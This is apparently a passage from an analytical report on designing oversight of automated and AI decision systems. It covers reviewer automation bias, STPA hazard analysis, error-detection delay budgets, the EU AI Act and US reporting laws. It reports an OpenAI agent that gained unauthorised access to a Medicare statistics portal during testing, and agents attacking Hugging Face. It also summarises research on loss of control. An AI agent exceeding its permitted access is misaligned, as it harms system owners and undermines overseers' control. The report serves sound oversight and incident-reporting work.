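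In Allegheny County, workers also reduced a racial disparity in investigations. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that if the county had followed its algorithm alone, the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points with workers making the decisions. A smaller gap does not by itself show that the county investigated the right families.

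The strongest evidence for combining people and software comes from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. Half had their X-ray images read by two radiologists, as usual. For the other half, software estimated the risk of cancer, sent most images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists made the final decisions. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with 44% fewer readings. To see whether the extra detections mattered, Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) compared the rates of cancers appearing between screenings. These cancers were no more common with the software, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

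Radiologists are in a much better position than the officers who worked on Robodebt. They can see the whole image, have years of training, and can call a woman back for further tests that show whether the suspicion was right.

People can still follow bad advice from software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

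The two findings are compatible. The Swedish trial measured how well the whole arrangement worked with good software, while the experiment measured what happens when the software is wrong. Because the Swedish software was good, radiologists who relied on it too much seldom made mistakes as a result. If an update made that software worse, the trial would not show how many of its new mistakes radiologists would catch.

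Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills people need to review its decisions. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital could have someone review every decision and still slowly become less able to correct the software.

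## Designing oversight of automated decision systems

A reviewer is one more controller in a structure that already has several. The agency running the software must still decide which errors matter, who is told about them and who may stop the program. The procedure below applies the four conditions for control, and the delays between them, to those decisions. It uses the example throughout of an invented agency whose software decides 10,000 benefit claims a day.

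1. Name the harms, and the limits that would prevent them.
2. Draw every controller, from the software to the regulator.
3. Write down each controller's goal, authority, process model, feedback and delay.
4. Look for missing and conflicting links.
5. Plant a fault and see whether the whole loop corrects it.

A limit is useful only if somebody can check it. An inspector can check "The agency may not reduce a payment without evidence of income for that fortnight", and this limit would have ruled out Robodebt's income averaging. "The system must be fair" is too vague, because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the software had broken it. The drawing should include parties that seldom appear on an organisation chart, such as the supplier that updates the software and the tribunal that hears appeals.

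For the invented agency, the third step might produce this table.

| Controller | Goal | Authority | Process model | Feedback | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Apply the eligibility rules | Grants or refuses claims | The rules and the claimant's data | None after the decision | Seconds |
| Reviewer | Correct decisions | Can change one case | Training and the case file | Evidence from the claimant | A day |
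| Operations manager | Short queues, low cost | Can request a new version | Monthly totals | Number of claims completed | A month |
| Supplier | Renewal of its contract | Can change the software | Test results | Fault reports from the manager | Weeks |
| Tribunal | Lawful decisions | Can reverse one case | The law and the evidence in one appeal | Appeals | Six months |
| Regulator | Compliance with the law | Can order the agency to stop | The agency's annual report | Complaints and incident reports | A year |

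The reviewer and the tribunal see wrong decisions but can correct them only one case at a time. The supplier, who can change the rule, hears only what the manager passes on, and the manager's figures count completed claims whether or not they were decided correctly. The manager's goal also conflicts with the reviewer's, because every claim a reviewer reopens lengthens the queue. The agency could fix most of these problems by sending a weekly count of corrected and reversed decisions, sorted by reason, to a named person who can suspend a rule.

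For each limit on the software, it helps to ask who would first notice a breach, who could stop the software, and how word of the breach would reach them. In the Robodebt scheme, the tribunal's rulings did not reach the people who could have stopped the software.

The last step is to check whether the links work. Suppose the agency invents 20 claimants, puts a known error in each file and sends the files through the usual channels. If reviewers catch 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere between 36% and 81%. This tests only the reviewers. To test the loop, the agency can plant a wrong rule in a copy of the software that handles only invented claims, and time how long somebody takes to order a stop. The person running the exercise must be able to call it off and keep the invented claims away from real payments.

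The test result depends on which faults are planted. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic would catch every wrong sum but miss a faulty rule that averages income over the year. People outside the team that built the software should therefore choose at least some of the faults. Even then, a good result shows only that the loop can correct the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

### A delay budget

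Suppose an update raises the software's error rate from 2% to 3%, which adds 100 wrong decisions a day. Staff investigate a random sample of decisions and count the errors. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of cases they need is

n = [1.645·√(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842·√(0.03 × 0.97)]² / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,400

The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. A sample of this size would contain about 28 errors at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and staff would raise the alarm at 37. Collecting the sample takes 28 days at 50 reviews a day, or seven days at 200. If managers then take 30 days to decide on a response and the supplier takes 14 to repair the software, the extra wrong decisions total 7,200 at 50 reviews a day, or 5,100 at 200.

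| Arrangement | Days to detect | Days to decide | Days to repair | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews a day | 28 | 30 | 14 | 7,200 |
| 200 reviews a day | 7 | 30 | 14 | 5,100 |
| 50 reviews, decision within a week | 28 | 7 | 14 | 4,900 |
| 200 reviews, decision within a week | 7 | 7 | 14 | 2,800 |
| 50 reviews, stop at the alarm | 28 | 0 | 0 | 2,800 |
| 200 reviews, stop at the alarm | 7 | 0 | 0 | 700 |

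Deciding within a week saves slightly more time than quadrupling the sample from 50 to 200 reviews a day, and probably costs much less. If a proper investigation takes two hours, the 150 extra reviews require about 43 more people working seven-hour days. They have to work all year, because nobody knows when the error rate will rise. A faster decision may need only a manager who is available every week and has the power to act. Extra reviews also bring diminishing returns, since doubling the sample again to 400 a day saves only another three and a half days.

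The size of the rise changes the comparison.

| Error rate rises from 2% to | Cases needed | Extra errors, 50 reviews a day | Extra errors, 200 reviews a day | Extra errors, 50 reviews and a stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 31,000 | 13,400 | 4,000 | 12,500 |
| 3% | 1,400 | 7,200 | 5,100 | 2,800 |
| 10% | 40 | 35,800 | 35,400 | 640 |

When the software fails badly, staff find out within a day, and nearly all the harm happens while they wait for a decision and a repair. Giving staff the authority to stop the software then prevents far more harm than extra sampling. If the error rate rises only to 2.2%, 50 reviews a day would take about 20 months to detect the change, so extra sampling prevents more harm. The two measures prevent about the same amount when the rate rises to 2.7%. An agency that can afford only one should therefore choose according to whether it is more worried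 about a sudden failure or a small, lasting error.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the sample must be about twice as large. A rise can also begin halfway through a sample, and the agency will miss it in one sample out of five. Looking at groups of claimants separately can speed up detection. If the whole rise to 3% falls on a group that makes up a tenth of all claims, that group's error rate goes from 2% to 12%. Three errors among 35 of its cases would trigger an alarm, and at 50 reviews a day reviewers would see that many of its cases within a week. But an agency that tests ten groups separately will have many more false alarms.

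False alarms matter more when an alarm stops the software. With a new sample every week, staff would get a false alarm about every 20 weeks. Even when the alarm is real, stopping the software would delay 440,000 claims during the 44 days it takes to decide and repair, and the software would have decided 97% of them correctly. Whoever can stop the software should therefore also be able to return to the previous version, which works if an update caused the errors but not if a change in claimants' lives did. Staff could also let the software keep granting claims while they hold back the refusals.

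Wahlström and Rollenhagen describe the grace rule in nuclear engineering, under which designers ensure that operators need not act for a minimum period, often 30 minutes, after something goes wrong. The agency could similarly wait seven days before any cut to an existing payment takes effect. With 200 reviews a day and authority to stop, staff would usually detect the rise before the first wrong cut took effect. The agency would pay an extra week of benefits to people who are no longer entitled to them. The delay is worthwhile for cuts, but not for new claims, where waiting harms the claimant.

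### Applications of STPA to AI

The first four steps of the procedure draw heavily on STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method. Researchers have only recently begun applying STPA to advanced AI systems.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied STPA to a published outline of a safety case for controlling an AI agent and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. It recommends that companies without a structured method try STPA on one threat, with one or two people. Someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks, and parts of the analysis would be reusable. It also recommends that developers name their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks, which set out how they manage dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could then at least judge whether the method could find a given hazard.

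*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) concludes that a combination of AI systems may be hazardous even when each operates exactly as its developers trained it to. This conclusion also fits the overheated reactor in England. The method works for non-physical harms too. *E-LENS* (2025) uses it for AI ethics and counts loss of fairness or reputation among the losses to prevent.

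*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the most specific result. It addresses the hazard that a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards by requiring that safeguards and oversight always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they do not, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do.

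This constraint is hard to enforce because developers learn what a model can do by testing it. Their process model is therefore always somewhat out of date, and the model may do something in use that no test covered. The second half of the constraint is more practical because developers can act on it before testing is complete. For instance, if nobody has yet tested whether an agent can break into websites, the developer can restrict it to an approved list of sites.

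These findings are all possible causes of harm or possible safeguards. They do not show that a developer who used STPA would have fewer incidents. Researchers could test that with the method used at the fertiliser plant, working only from records made before a known incident. AI companies have now had enough incidents for such a test.

### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act covers much of the same loop for high-risk systems, which include software that decides on public benefits, jobs or credit.

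| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider (the developer) | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 26 | Deployer (the user organisation) | Assign competent people with authority to oversee it, monitor it, and suspend it if it presents a risk | The same dates |
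| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | 2 August 2026, with some doubt |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | 2 August 2026, with some doubt |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for the listed high-risk uses had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators blame the delay on the late preparation of technical standards and of the national bodies meant to check compliance. The regulators' own control loop was therefore too slow for the timetable they had set.

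Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, are in a different chapter from the delayed rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendments kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026 for provisions without their own date. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* accordingly lists both duties as in force from that day. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and a provider might argue that it has little to monitor or report until the other high-risk rules apply. It would be safer to treat both duties as already binding.

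Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. These limits would greatly improve on the invented agency's 30 days of deliberation.

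They may not apply to the agency's problem, though. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% does not in itself meet this definition. Somebody would have to show that the wrong refusals infringed claimants' fundamental rights, which takes time. Until then, the agency depends on the monitoring required by Articles 26 and 72, neither of which sets a sample size or a deadline for detecting a rise.

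Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require most of what a reviewer needs, including awareness that people tend to trust software too much, but neither requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. An agency could comply by appointing trained reviewers who can stop the system, even if a test with a planted fault would show that they seldom do.

Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce an output, so a program that only applies rules its authors wrote probably falls outside the definition. Australia's Robodebt was such a program. A European agency that copied it might therefore escape these duties despite deciding hundreds of thousands of cases.

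### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

The California and New York laws regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, not the agencies that use software to decide claims. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

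California defines an incident narrowly, covering deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. As in the EU, the reporting period starts when the developer knows about the incident. These laws can shorten the time a company takes to decide whether to report an incident, but not the time it takes to discover one, so a company that never searches its records may never have anything to report.

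### Reporting the Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows how long each part of a report can take. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending during an internal test gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held no patient records. The dates below come from the public announcement and from government documents released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises.

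| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
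| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement makes the incident public | 97 |

Some reports, including Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, date the incident to 18 June, which gives a gap of 84 days before the company told the government. That count combines the California date of the intrusion with the Australian date of the email, 10 September. In either time zone, the gap was 83 days.

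Detection took 54 of the 88 days before the portal went offline. OpenAI found the incident in a review of past agent activity that it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Australian government had not detected it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the incident might have remained undiscovered if the company had not sent the email.

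OpenAI then took 29 days to send its email after making its record. The company attributed this delay to checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the inquiry in October that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. This is the right lesson for a vulnerability, because the owner can close it before anyone knows exactly what happened. Services Australia needed only four days to confirm the vulnerability and take the portal down after its staff saw the email.

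A legal deadline would have helped less than the public anger at the 83-day delay suggests. If OpenAI first knew on 12 August, 54 days after the event, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August (day 69) and a 72-hour limit by 15 August (day 57). Neither would have shortened the first 54 days. California's law would probably not have required a report anyway, since nobody was hurt and the known facts do not suggest a catastrophic risk. The event also seems not to meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, and the AI Act largely excludes testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

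Reports to a state office or a national authority may also not reach the owner of the affected system. On the diagram from the design procedure, this would be a missing link between the developer and the people whose computers its agents can reach. OpenAI had to improvise this link, and used a mailbox for security tips from the public. Australia's AI Safety Institute was not included in the route until a minister's adviser asked on 19 September whether anyone had contacted it.

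On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the Australian government had accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by AI. At the time of the breach, the companies could choose whether to tell anyone, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that can impose penalties. The government has published the review's 18 recommendations but not the full report, so outsiders still cannot see why government systems missed the intrusion. The police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

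The new law would do more if it also required developers to keep and regularly search records of what their agents do. This can be expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Searching each week's new records would spread the cost and could reduce the 54 days to about seven, provided the search detects the intrusion.

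### Whether developers can state the limits in advance

A fair objection to the procedure is that it begins with limits, even though nobody knows everything a new AI system might do. Wahlström and Rollenhagen concede more generally that nobody can guarantee in advance that a safety case is complete, and they rely on experience to keep it up to date.

Nuclear designers face the same difficulty and partly avoid it by designing for a limited set of severe events. A plant that can cope with each of these can also cope with a range of milder ones. This approach works for the size of an error rate, because a loop that quickly detects a rise to 3% will also detect a rise to 10%, but it works badly for kinds of error, because software can handle a complicated claim and then fail on a simple one.

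The objection is strongest against limits that describe how software might go wrong, but limits on what software may do to people are easier to state. Benefit law already specifies when an agency may reduce a payment, and enforcing it does not require predicting every software fault. Limits are harder to write for an agent that can use the whole internet. Before June 2026, its developer could still have written that an agent doing research must not run commands on other people's servers, without foreseeing the Medicare portal or the method of entry. But a list of such rules will never be complete, which is a reason to restrict an agent's access more tightly than a benefit program's.

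### When reviewers share the developer's goals

Reviewers may also want the system to pass. The 737 MAX showed the danger of having a manufacturer pay the people who check its work. Leveson also blames the timing of reviews. By the time assurance staff examine a finished system, major changes are so expensive that the staff face strong pressure not to find serious problems, and they end up trying to show that the system is safe. She cites the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report found that its safety assessors had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for dangerous design features.

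An independent reviewer who arrives a week before launch will face some of the same pressure. Reviewing the limits and the control structure before anyone builds the software would reduce that pressure. Planted faults also help, because the number caught does not depend on anyone's opinion of the system. However, the developer must not know the faults beforehand, or it can prepare staff for the test.

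Outside reviewers are useful only if they understand the technology. Australia wants its AI Safety Institute to assess models independently, and the Australian Computer Society has asked where the qualified people will come from. Reviewers who come from the companies they assess and hope to return to them may share those companies' goals.

### Whether reports will swamp the regulator

Mandatory reporting can produce more reports than a regulator can investigate. Suppose a regulator can investigate 40 reports a week and receives 50. After a year, 520 reports are waiting and a new one will wait 13 weeks, so a company's reporting within 72 hours achieves very little.

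IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports on an audit that found privacy incidents at Services Australia rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25. Between July 2019 and June 2025, the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time. The audit does not prove that volume caused the delays, because it also found poor record-keeping and no overall plan for managing privacy risk.

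The Medicare incident gives the objection little support, since security staff saw OpenAI's email after only about 36 hours. But that was a single email, and OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations about its agents. A general duty to report would also cover its competitors.

The regulator would do better to require a short standard report of every incident than to raise the threshold for reporting. A higher threshold would shorten the queue, but the regulator would lose the minor incidents that reveal a pattern when pooled. Each report would go to both the regulator and the owner of the affected system, who can often act without waiting for an official. Investigators could then take the cases where harm may be continuing, plus a random sample of the rest. If the sample included many serious cases, the regulator would know that it was choosing cases badly or needed more staff.
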